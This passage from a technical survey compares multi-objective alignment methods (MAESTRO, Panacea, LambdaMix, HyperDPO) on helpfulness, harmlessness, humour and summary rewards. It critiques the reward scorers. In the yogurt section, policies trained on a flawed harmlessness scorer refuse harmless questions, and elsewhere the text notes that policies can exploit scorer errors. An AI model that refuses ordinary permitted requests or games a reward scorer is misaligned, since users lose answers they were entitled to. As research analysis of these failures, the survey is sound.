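The adversary also scores each answer between 0 and 1 by comparing its reward with those of the other seven, because an objective with a larger numerical scale would dominate if it used the raw rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the update a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the objective. Rescaling each reward to a known range gave similar fronts. The comparisons just mean that the developer doesn't need to know the range in advance.

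A low score doesn't always mean the policy needs more training. In the earlier example of the cautious, balanced and bold policies, the best possible weighted sum was 4.2 at (0.2, 0.8) but only 3.5 at equal weights, because the objectives conflict. An adversary that chooses weights where the score is low would therefore favour near-equal weights even if the policy were already optimal. Choosing weights where the policy's score is furthest below the best attainable score would be better, but measuring that gap would require a specialist at every weight vector.

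Lee and colleagues report that the adversary concentrates on conflicting trade-offs in the interior. This makes the method's success with humour puzzling, since drawing from a fixed distribution concentrated at the centre made that front collapse. One possible reason is that the adversary starts from uniform draws, so the model may learn the extremes before training shifts to the middle. The two $\alpha$'s can also differ, which lets the distribution lean to one side, as none of the three fixed settings could.

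### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with other methods at eleven weight vectors. Bone Soups was the strongest rival on both assistant tasks. Hypervolumes are averages over five runs, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness against helpfulness:

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summaries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
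| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **8.87** | **1.48** | **8.95** |

A more direct test of MAESTRO's purpose is the weighted score at the weight vector where each method performed worst. For harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 0.76 and Bone Soups scored 0.41. For humour against helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 1.08 and Bone Soups scored 0.67. MAESTRO also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with held-out reward models.

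In one BeaverTails prompt, the user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO listed deer, ducks, elk, bears and several others. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

The middle answer is a compromise between the two extremes rather than a random choice of one. The refusal is less impressive, because hunting is legal in many places and a short answer with safety advice would do little harm. But that setting doesn't penalize unhelpful answers, so nothing pushes the model toward a better one.

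MAESTRO did less well on summaries. Its advantage over Bone Soups in hypervolume was well within the variation between runs. At the weight vector where it did worst, it scored −0.28, behind Bone Soups at −0.18 and slightly behind both RiC and Rewarded Soups. Its average weighted score ranked third among the five methods Lee and colleagues measured.

They attribute this to the rewards, which barely conflict on that task. If nearly the same summary is best at every setting, the adversary has no especially hard settings to find. When they replaced the summary-quality scorer with another one, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point, and even the results from separate specialists spread out only slightly.

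MAESTRO can also follow percentages for objectives it hasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and they also tried the reverse. The transferred policies covered most of a front, and their range was four to five times that of a model given only ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

They conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to act on a stated preference. But the test is easier than it sounds, because helpfulness appears in both pairs of objectives. The helpfulness scorer gives higher scores to thorough answers and the humour scorer to brief, casual ones, so a policy that had only learned to become more or less helpful on request would still move some way along the new front. Two entirely new objectives would be a better test.

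MAESTRO's full prompt includes the percentages, a short description of each objective, and an instruction to prefer the one with the higher weight. Removing the descriptions and instruction reduced coverage at the extremes, especially for humour. Their inclusion may partly explain why MAESTRO can steer well on a plain weighted sum when MOC without its penalty could not. MOC's prompt gives only a label and a number for each reward, so the model has to learn what the labels mean from the rewards alone.

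### How much the comparisons prove

On the assistant tasks, MAESTRO matched or exceeded specialists trained separately for each of the eleven weight vectors, with less than a tenth of their total training compute. A specialist that has reached its optimum can't be beaten at its own weights, so the ones MAESTRO exceeded must have stopped short of theirs. A conditioned policy might improve more on the same number of prompts because what it learns at one setting can help at others. MOC also beat its specialists, but He and colleagues trained only five of them, which leaves gaps in their front and lowers its hypervolume.

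Lee and colleagues also point out a disadvantage of sharing one model. A policy that ignored the weights while training on weights drawn uniformly would in effect maximize half of each reward, while a specialist maximizes the whole of one. The same KL penalty would then hold the shared policy back twice as strongly. Dividing the penalty by the number of objectives corrects for this, and it improved MAESTRO's fronts. Those runs also allowed the model to move further from its starting point, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

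Lee and colleagues changed some rival methods from the versions in their original papers. They left out the final step of Bone Soups, which moves the mixture further from the starting model, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. They also used a main share of 0.7 after finding that the front collapsed at 0.6. Leaving out the final step makes the comparison cleaner but may have lowered Bone Soups' performance. However, MAESTRO had the better front at all three learning rates at which they compared the two methods.

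Online DPO performed worst. Lee and colleagues had no runnable code from Gupta and colleagues, so they wrote their own version and tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and Dirichlet settings. Online DPO's results stayed close together across all weight vectors. More passes through the data raised the scores slightly but did not spread them out.

Lee and colleagues treat the collapse as a result of their own setup, not a flaw in the method. They suggest that LLaMA-2-7B's answers didn't vary enough at the start. Online DPO learns to steer only from pairs in which each answer is better on a different objective, so a model that rarely writes such pairs has little to learn from. Lee and colleagues also trained only low-rank adapters, while Gupta and colleagues started with instruction-tuned PaLM 2 models and updated all of their parameters. Lee and colleagues describe the original model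 as larger and its training as longer.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues also got a strong front from the smaller of their two PaLM 2 models. To separate the other causes, someone would have to run both methods from the same instruction-tuned model, once with adapters and once with full fine-tuning.

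## Panacea and LambdaMix: mixing small adapters

Low-rank adapters let the weight vector change a model's parameters directly, as in Conditional Language Policy, but they need only a small fraction of the storage.

An adapter leaves the original model frozen and adds a correction to some of its matrices. The attention layers of LLaMA-7B use 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which have about 16.8 million entries each. A rank-8 adapter builds the correction by multiplying a 4,096-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together have only 65,536 entries. This limits the correction to eight independent directions.

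### Weights as singular values

The design of Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, starts from a form of adapter that separates directions from strengths. The correction is a sum of fixed patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and a *singular value* sets its strength. Normally, training learns all the singular values. Panacea learns eight of them and sets one more for each objective from the weight vector:

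$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top+s\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,p_iq_i^\top$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix. The first sum is the same at every setting, so it holds whatever helps all the objectives. In the second sum, $p_iq_i^\top$ is the pattern for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The scaling factor $s$ is learned separately for each matrix.

Take a two-by-two matrix with $s=0.2$, and leave out the shared patterns. Suppose the creativity pattern has 0.5 in all four places, and the safety pattern has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. With weights of 0.8 on creativity and 0.2 on safety, the correction is

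$$0.2\left[0.8\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+0.2\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.06\\0.06&0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

Reversing the weights leaves the diagonal at 0.10 and turns each 0.06 into −0.06. In a real model, the same two weights change every adapted matrix at once.

Zhong and colleagues train the model in the usual way, by drawing a weight vector, inserting it into every layer and optimizing the weighted sum of the objectives. They more often draw vectors that put all the weight on one objective, so that each pattern learns its own objective. The design works with PPO, DPO or supervised fine-tuning.

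The scaling factor was essential because the learned singular values were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, and a raw weight of 0.8 would have been far larger than them. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed factors from 1 down to 0.00001, and all of them gave much worse fronts than learned ones. Adapting only the attention layers, only the other layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the whole model, but adapting only the last ten layers worked worse. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with CLP, where copying only the final layer often gave poor control.

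Adapters also solve a problem CLP has when every user wants a different setting. A server can compute the adapter's contribution separately and add it to the frozen model's output, so requests with different weight vectors can share one copy of the model.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front if training reaches the highest possible average over weight vectors. They assume that the adapted model can reach the best possible weighted sum at every weight vector and that the available policies can represent every probability distribution over responses.

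The proof uses the first section's point that weighted sums can reach the whole front when policies can randomize. If the trained model were suboptimal for more than a negligible share of weight vectors, its average would be below the maximum, contradicting the premise. A similar argument covers the Tchebycheff rule.

Zhong and colleagues call the assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first one assumes away most of the difficulty. With two objectives, moving from one corner to the other changes each matrix along only two directions. That may be too narrow a change to turn the best creative model into the best safe one. The theorem also doesn't address whether training gets close to the maximum.

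### Panacea's experiments

The main experiments tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B themselves because open models with extensive safety training were hard to steer towards helping with hazardous requests. How far a model can be steered therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

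With PPO, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 against 517 for Rewarded Soups on LLaMA-7B, and 840 against 519 on LLaMA-2-7B. Panacea also had a better Pareto front than eleven specialists, each trained for one weight vector. With DPO, the gap between Panacea and Rewarded Soups nearly vanished. On LLaMA-7B, Panacea scored 0.322, Rewarded Soups 0.319, and the Tchebycheff version of Panacea 0.317. The DPO figures come from a different test, which measures how often the model correctly ranks two existing answers and doesn't require it to generate text.

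In one published example, the model's behaviour changed unevenly as weight moved from harmlessness to helpfulness. When asked about ways to steal a car, it refused with all the weight on harmlessness but listed several methods with a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness. Further increases mostly added detail.

Panacea is also one of the few steerable models with creativity among its objectives. Zhong and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer ordinary instructions in a "creative" way, then in nine other ways: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They trained Panacea to imitate all ten sets of answers and scored it on each quality by the probability it assigned to the corresponding test answers. The creativity score therefore measures how well Panacea imitates Llama 3's answers when Llama 3 is told to be creative.

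The table gives the hypervolumes for three to ten of these qualities. The last column shows the advantage per quality if it were spread evenly. For instance, reaching 28 percent further on each of ten qualities multiplies the hypervolume by about 12.

| Qualities | Rewarded Soups | Panacea | Equivalent advantage per quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 33% |
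| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | about 28% |

Zhong and colleagues emphasize that Panacea is an order of magnitude better with ten qualities. That advantage grows mostly because the score multiplies more dimensions together. The advantage per quality is fairly steady from four qualities up, which is still a good result because Panacea shares one small adapter among all ten objectives. They repeated only the LLaMA-2-7B experiment with PPO, using three random seeds, and Panacea beat the soup on all of them.

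### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

Panacea gives each objective a single direction per matrix. LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras whose spans appeared in the first section, gives each objective a whole rank-8 adapter:

$$W(w)=W_0+c\,\big(w_1B_1A_1+\dots+w_mB_mA_m\big)$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two thin matrices of adapter $i$, and $c$ is a fixed scaling constant, set to 16. This applies CLP's parameter mixing to adapters, and both adapters are trained on answers generated by their mixture. Moving between two objectives can change a weight matrix along up to 16 directions, compared with two in Panacea.

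For each prompt, the mixed model writes a group of eight answers, and both reward models score all of them. Training then uses GRPO, with one change to how it combines the rewards. For reward $k$ and answer $i$, the calculation is

$$z_{k,i}=\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad u_i=\sum_k w_k\,z_{k,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\mu_{\mathcal B}}{\sigma_{\mathcal B}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. The rewards are thus *standardized* before the weights combine them. The last step standardizes the totals over the whole batch $\mathcal B$, which contains eight groups. Answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more probable.

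Suppose a group has four answers to a risky question, and the harmlessness scorer happens to use a much larger scale than the helpfulness scorer. The last three columns give $u_i$ at three settings, with the weight on helpfulness first:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 40 | −0.71 | −0.03 | **0.64** |
| Careful answer | 5 | 30 | 0.42 | **0.47** | 0.52 |
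| Vague but risky answer | 3 | 10 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| Full answer | 7 | 0 | **0.71** | 0.03 | −0.64 |

Helpfulness scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.58, so the full answer is 1.16 standard deviations above average on helpfulness. It is 1.10 below average on harmlessness. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), its total is 0.8 × 1.16 − 0.2 × 1.10, or 0.71. Without standardization, the weighted sums would be 8.8 for the refusal and 5.6 for the full answer, so training would encourage refusals even though helpfulness has four fifths of the weight.

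The idea comes from *GDPO* (2026), which points out a second problem with adding rewards before standardizing them. Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 for passing or failing each of two tests. If one answer fails both tests, the sums are 0 and 1 when the other passes one test, and 0 and 2 when it passes both. Ordinary GRPO standardizes these sums, so the better answer gets the same credit in both cases. Standardizing each reward separately gives it twice as much credit for passing both tests as for passing one.

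However, standardization changes what a weight means. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that the method need not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. If eight poems about autumn are all perfectly safe and their harmlessness scores differ only by hundredths, standardizing stretches those differences to the same size as real differences in quality, and the safety weight then rewards noise.

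The choice of training weights is also unusual. Each update uses one vector from a cycle of four: the two corners, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. The vectors start at equal weights and move outward. By update 30 of 500, the corner vectors are already about (0.975, 0.025) and (0.025, 0.975). About half the training is therefore near the corners, where almost all of each update goes to one adapter, and a quarter is at the exact midpoint. Other settings, such as (0.7, 0.3), depend largely on interpolation between these points.

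### Results on three tasks

Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on three tasks, using Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI and three Qwen models from Alibaba with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The first task was to answer partly dangerous questions helpfully and harmlessly. The second was to solve school maths problems correctly while obeying two formatting rules, such as using at most 40 words and no commas. The third, tested only on the two larger Qwen models, was to rewrite online comments so that they kept their wording but gave fewer clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes.

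The table gives hypervolumes. The rivals include prompting, Panacea, MOC, several ways of merging separately trained adapters, and sets of five specialists.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without standardization | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.703 | **0.784** (expert routing) |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3-4B | **0.791** | 0.768 | 0.765 (merged adapters) |
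| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | **0.874** | 0.848 | 0.776 (prompting) |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3.6-27B | **0.855** | 0.827 | 0.796 (prompting) |
| Maths with rules, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 | **0.558** (expert routing) |
| Maths with rules, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | **0.737** | 0.599 (merged adapters) |
| Maths with rules, Qwen3.5-9B | **0.810** | 0.759 | 0.695 (specialists) |
| Maths with rules, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | **0.898** | 0.830 (specialists) |
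| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | **0.438** | 0.429 (expert routing) |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | **0.455** | 0.441 (specialists) |

LambdaMix and prompting differed more in control than in hypervolume. On Qwen3.5-9B, prompting had spans of only 0.300 for helpfulness and 0.379 for harmlessness, while LambdaMix's were close to 2 on both. Across the ten steps between LambdaMix's eleven settings, raising the weight on helpfulness lowered the helpfulness score once, and harmlessness had no such reversals. Prompting had three reversals on helpfulness and two on harmlessness. LambdaMix was less consistent on the smallest model, where harmlessness had three reversals and a span of only 0.32.

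The control works most clearly on the maths task. As the weight on correctness increased from 0 to 1, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47 to 95 percent and its compliance with the rules fell from 98 to 75 percent, with no reversals in either score. The two goals conflict because a 40-word limit leaves little room to work through a problem. Expert routing had a wider range of accuracy on this model but a lower hypervolume, because its extra settings were mostly less accurate.

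LambdaMix also needed only one training run and 32,000 sampled answers, the same as prompting. Merging two specialists took 64,000 sampled answers, expert routing 96,000, and a set of five specialists 160,000. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix stored 13.2 million adapter parameters, compared with 6.6 million for prompting and 33.1 million for the five specialists.

The comparisons with other steerable models need some care. The prompted model also learned slowly in the CLP experiments, so 500 updates may have been too few. Its prompts identified the objectives only by labels such as "pku_helpfulness", whereas MAESTRO's prompts explain what each objective means. Panacea hardly trained, finishing with a hypervolume of 0.691 on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.685 for the starting model. The shared learning rate was 2,000 times lower than the one Zhong and colleagues used with PPO, and Panacea's scaling factors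 start at zero, so the weight vector may never have gained much influence. The results are therefore good evidence that LambdaMix learns to steer quickly, but weaker evidence that Panacea's design can't do the same.

### Why the mixture and the rewards must vary together

The weight vector does two jobs in LambdaMix. It mixes the adapters that write the answers, and it decides which answers training encourages. Karouzos and Aletras tested each job separately by fixing the other at equal weights throughout training. They then evaluated every version of Qwen3.5-9B at the same eleven mixtures:

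| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | **0.874** | **1.93** | **1.98** |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

When only the mixture varies, some updates train mostly the first adapter and others mostly the second, but all of them use the same balance of rewards. Both adapters therefore learn the same behavior, so changing their proportions later makes little difference.

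When only the reward weights vary, the model generates every answer with the same equal mixture of adapters. One update rewards helpfulness and the next harmlessness, but the model gets no signal of which applies, so at best it learns an average. As with CLP, updates at an equal mixture also do nothing to make the adapters specialize.

A mixture dominated by the first adapter learns mainly from the first reward only when the mixture and the reward weights vary together. The same pattern held on the other tasks. In the maths task, for example, the accuracy span was 0.287 for the full method, 0.050 when only the mixture varied and 0.017 when only the reward weights varied.

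The equal-weights version from the first section, shown in the last row, already beats prompting's hypervolume of 0.776, so nearly half of LambdaMix's advantage over prompting remains without training across weight vectors. That part may come from having a second adapter or from how the adapters are initialized, both of which stayed fixed in this experiment.

### When standardization helps

Standardization raised the hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two scorers are separate networks whose scores have no natural common scale. On the maths task, it helped two models and hurt two. It hurt both models on rewriting, where LambdaMix with standardization did worse on Qwen3.5-9B than expert routing, merged adapters and even the barely trained Panacea.

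In the last two tasks, both rewards already run from 0 to 1, so standardizing has less to correct. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that it then shifts the balance towards whichever reward varies least within a group. A failure therefore counts for much more when it is rare. If one of eight answers breaks a rule, it scores about 2.5 standard deviations below average, but if four break it, each scores only about 0.9 below.

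The rewriting test was too small to settle whether standardization helps. It had 111 comments, and LambdaMix's results on hiding personal clues spanned a range of eight comments with standardization and thirteen without. Standardization also removed three reversals on the larger model but lowered hypervolume somewhat. A developer would have to try both versions on the rewards they actually plan to use.

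### Routing among experts

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that beat LambdaMix on Olmo. The method starts with a specialist already trained for each objective. Li and colleagues compress each specialist into an adapter, then merge specialists to make further adapters for intermediate balances. Small *routers*, each trained for one weight vector, set how much of each adapter to use. For a new weight vector, the system combines the routers trained for the nearest existing vectors.

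LambdaMix uses the same proportions for every prompt, but a router can vary them by layer and by input. In principle, a router could use more of a safety adapter for a question about explosives than for a request for a sonnet, even at the same setting.

Li and colleagues argue that one model trained across all weight vectors often does worse at a given setting than a specialist trained for it. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite with Panacea, and LambdaMix at equal weights beat all ten specialists in its comparison on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Specialists may need longer training to show their advantage. On Olmo, the routing system used two fully trained specialists and three times as many sampled answers as LambdaMix. Olmo also started with by far the lowest scores of the four models, so it may have had the most to gain from the extra training.

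In their own experiments, Li and colleagues' fronts dominated those of Rewarded Soups and multi-objective decoding, and beat RiC's in five of seven comparisons. But in a test with five objectives, routing responded less than RiC to an increase in the weight on verbosity. When that weight rose from 0.2 to 0.33, the verbosity score rose by 1.8 points with routing and by 6.1 with RiC, although routing had the higher average score at both settings.

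### Turning the weights into a prefix

Another option is to leave the adapter unchanged and put the weights into the model's input as numbers instead of words. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) places eight trainable "virtual tokens" before the prompt, which are lists of numbers in the form the model uses internally for real words. Two small networks convert the weight vector into a grid of multipliers that scales each number in the virtual tokens. The name comes from *hypernetwork*, a network that produces settings for another network. A later version of the paper is called *COS-DPO* (2024).

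During training, HyperDPO draws weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution and uses them to weight the sum of one DPO loss per objective. It needs labelled pairs for each objective but no reward models or newly sampled answers. On a seven-billion-parameter model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, HyperDPO reached a hypervolume of 0.1689, compared with 0.1427 for a soup of two DPO specialists and 0.1687 for separate models trained for each weight vector. HyperDPO took about 2.4 hours to train, and the separate models took 26.

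Those hypervolumes measure how closely the model's probabilities agree with people's choices between existing answers. Ren and colleagues did not score text that the steered models wrote, so the results don't show how much a different weight vector would change a reply.

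## What the humour and harmlessness scores reward

A hypervolume is only as meaningful as the scores used to compute it. When researchers compared RiC, MAESTRO and the soups on assistant conversations, they took those scores from three small public models. Yang and colleagues used these models in RiC to label the training answers, filter the new ones and grade the final results. Lee and colleagues reused all three, so every method in their comparison was trained on the same scores later used to evaluate it.

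### Three small scorers

The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers are versions of GPT-2 large, an older language model with about 0.8 billion parameters, roughly a ninth the size of the policies they grade. Each was trained on the matching half of HH-RLHF. Their documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Ray2333's *gpt2 large harmless reward model* and *gpt2 large helpful reward model*, gives accuracies of 73.7 and 72.6 percent on test data, where guessing would get 50 percent. Each scorer therefore gives a higher score to the answer that people rejected roughly one time in four. Some of those cases reflect disagreement among people, but a policy that trains against a scorer for thousands of steps has many chances to find answers that the scorer gets wrong.

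The humour scorer, *humor-no-humor*, is a small classifier trained to distinguish jokes from other text. Its F1 score on its own test data is 0.95 out of 1, so it misses few jokes and raises few false alarms there. The sections of its documentation on training data and intended uses are blank. Lee and colleagues use the classifier's raw score for the "joke" category as the reward. A higher score means that the text looks more like a joke, not necessarily that it is funnier.

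Hardly any of an assistant's answers are jokes, so the humour classifier mostly ranks texts of a kind it probably never trained on. Lee and colleagues note that the classifier scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations, and they wrote MAESTRO's prompt to match this preference. The prompt defines humour as keeping the answer short and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides, and helpfulness as giving a thorough, professional answer full of facts. Much of the measured trade-off between humour and helpfulness is therefore between short, chatty answers and long, informative ones.

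This makes the humour score a poor stand-in for creativity. A copied old joke would probably score higher than an inventive tragedy. The classifier also grades each text separately, so a model could tell every user the same joke without lowering its score, although variety is a large part of what people want from a creative model. A novelist who put all the weight on this score would be more likely to get a joke than a chapter.

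### Scoring the same answers again

To check whether the fronts depended on these particular scorers, Lee and colleagues regraded each method's existing answers with held-out reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. Since the answers stayed the same, any change in the ranking had to come from the scorers.

MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC's front collapsed on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues think that RiC depends most on its scorers because it learns to reproduce particular values of their scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since the other methods also trained to raise the same scores. The KL penalty may have helped them by keeping their answers close to ordinary text, whereas RiC has no such penalty and its prompts specify scores at the edge of the range. RiC also had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails before the re-scoring, so it had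 less hypervolume to lose.

The test is good evidence that MAESTRO's advantage on this pair of objectives isn't only due to flaws in the two original scorers. But it didn't cover humour, where the original scorer is most doubtful, and the held-out models are also learned scorers, so they could share some of the same faults.

### The yogurt refusals

The re-scoring also exposed a fault in the harmlessness scorer. With most of the weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer questions that carry no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals high scores and the held-out scorer gave them low ones, so the same refusal could be scored positive in training and negative in the re-scoring.

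The scorer's training data may explain this. In the harmless half of HH-RLHF, people mostly tried to provoke bad replies, so refusing was often the better choice. A scorer trained on few ordinary questions could easily learn to reward refusals in general.

The effect on the fronts was large. Under the training scorer, moving weight towards harmlessness makes answers safer but less helpful, as expected. Under the held-out scorers, the same move makes answers worse on both objectives in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's HH-RLHF front. An operator who trusted the original curve would choose a setting that makes answers less helpful without making them safer.

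Lee and colleagues did not find this problem on BeaverTails, where the questions are harmful and refusing is the correct response, so they treat it as the cleaner comparison. It is cleaner for ranking the methods, but a dataset of harmful questions can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A policy trained on BeaverTails might refuse the yogurt question too. MAESTRO's refusal to name animals that people can hunt, described earlier, suggests that some BeaverTails questions are less clear-cut.

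### How often the scorers agree

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the objectives conflict before any reward training. They took answers from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and counted how often two scorers ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scorers would agree on 50 percent of pairs. The rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

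| Objectives | Data | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Summary quality (second scorer) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.8% | −0.185 |

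The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers thus rank two answers in opposite order about three times out of four. Lee and colleagues conclude that improving one of these objectives usually worsens the other.

The first two rows suggest that part of this conflict comes from the scorers. The agreement is almost identical on the two datasets, even though HH-RLHF has many ordinary questions that a model can answer fully and safely. If the conflict came only from dangerous questions, it should be weaker there. The yogurt refusals show how one scorer can reward detailed answers while the other rewards refusals, even when the question is safe.

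Lee and colleagues don't say whether both answers in a pair had to respond to the same question. If the questions could differ, that may explain some of the disagreement.

Individual pairs make it easier to separate real conflicts from artificial ones. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives several examples in which helpfulness and harmlessness scores point in opposite directions:

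| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| | Refuses | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, but offers legitimate guidance | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| | Refuses and warns about the law | −5.06 | 18.50 |

The example about the senator's address involves a real trade-off, because the first answer is dangerous for the same reason it is useful. Both answers about phishing are refusals, and most people would prefer the one that offers an alternative. But a weighted sum of these scores ranks the bare refusal higher once the weight on harmlessness exceeds about 0.73. Above that weight, training pushes the model towards curter refusals with little or no gain in actual safety. In another example, both answers are bare refusals, so neither ranking teaches the model anything about being both helpful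 and safe.

### When there is little to steer

Steering requires some disagreement between scorers. If two scorers ranked all answers identically, the same answer would be best at every weight vector. If their rankings are unrelated, a model may find answers that do well on both, in which case the weights again make little difference. Lee and colleagues use this to explain the results on summaries, where the scorers come closest to being unrelated. With the first quality scorer, other settings dominated many of the points on MAESTRO's front, and with the second, the front collapsed.

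However, the agreement rates for the two quality scorers differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so they can't explain why one pair left some room for steering and the other almost none. The rates describe ordinary answers from a model that hasn't trained on either reward. A front depends on the best answers that training can reach, and two scorers may conflict more or less on those answers than they do on average. A developer can take an agreement rate near or above 50 percent as a warning that there may be little to steer, but would have to train specialists at the two extremes to find out how much.

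### Averages and single answers

Even when average scores move in the right order, individual answers may not. Karouzos and Aletras give an example from LambdaMix on the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a question about popular manipulation techniques in marketing:

| Weight on harmlessness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines and offers ethical strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 |
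| 0.5 | Explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 0 | Explains how a high "original price" makes a discount look better, with a remark about ethics | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The helpfulness score rises steadily as its weight increases. The harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8, then rises to 7.8 when harmlessness has no weight. For this question, the balanced setting scores worse on both than that zero-weight setting.

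Over all 1,354 test questions, the same model's average harmlessness never moved in the wrong direction across the ten steps between settings. But the average had a total range of only 1.98, while the score on this one question moved 2.0 in the wrong direction. The scorer might be the cause, since a reader could reasonably find the advice about inflated prices no safer than the advice about scarcity. Random sampling can't be, because the model always chose its most probable next token.

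One published example can't show how common such reversals are, but an average can hide many of them. If a higher harmlessness weight raises the score by 0.2 on 95 out of 100 questions and lowers it by 3 on the other five, the average still rises by 0.04. The new setting would then be rated safer, which would be wrong if those five questions were the dangerous ones.

### Human ratings and safety tests

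Most of the experiments on conditioned policies use learned scorers or language models as judges. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also used human judges. It studied requests for different balances of helpfulness and verbosity, not safety, and one of its three models came from Directional Preference Alignment, the method that puts priorities in the prompt as a direction.

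The technique needs no further training. The model writes one answer at each of five nearby settings, instead of five answers at the requested setting. A reward model then scores all five using the original request and keeps the best. The baseline also writes five answers and keeps the best one, so the comparison is fair in terms of compute.

GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the new technique for the steerable model about 59 percent of the time on average. On one dataset, the win rate rose from 55 percent for the request closest to the training data to 69 percent for the one furthest from it. Crowd workers also preferred the technique's answers for all three models. So using a model's own setting may not be the best way to get what that setting describes, especially for unusual requests.

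These ratings support using automated scores to choose between answers, but they don't test steering directly. The workers compared two answers to the same request, so they never judged whether a different setting produced a noticeably different answer.

The result may not carry over to safety either. The technique relies on answers scoring similarly at neighbouring settings, and Mao and colleagues found that turning the preference direction by 5 or 10 degrees hardly changed the scores. They warn that this could fail where preferences change abruptly, as with a hard safety threshold. A nearby setting might then supply an answer that the requested setting would rule out.

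Automated judges also need to be checked against people. In *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be safe and helpful but has no adjustable weights, three crowd workers compared each of 50 pairs of answers. In 76 percent of cases, the automated judge agreed with the majority on which answer was more helpful. The workers agreed with one another only moderately, so no judge could have matched all of them.

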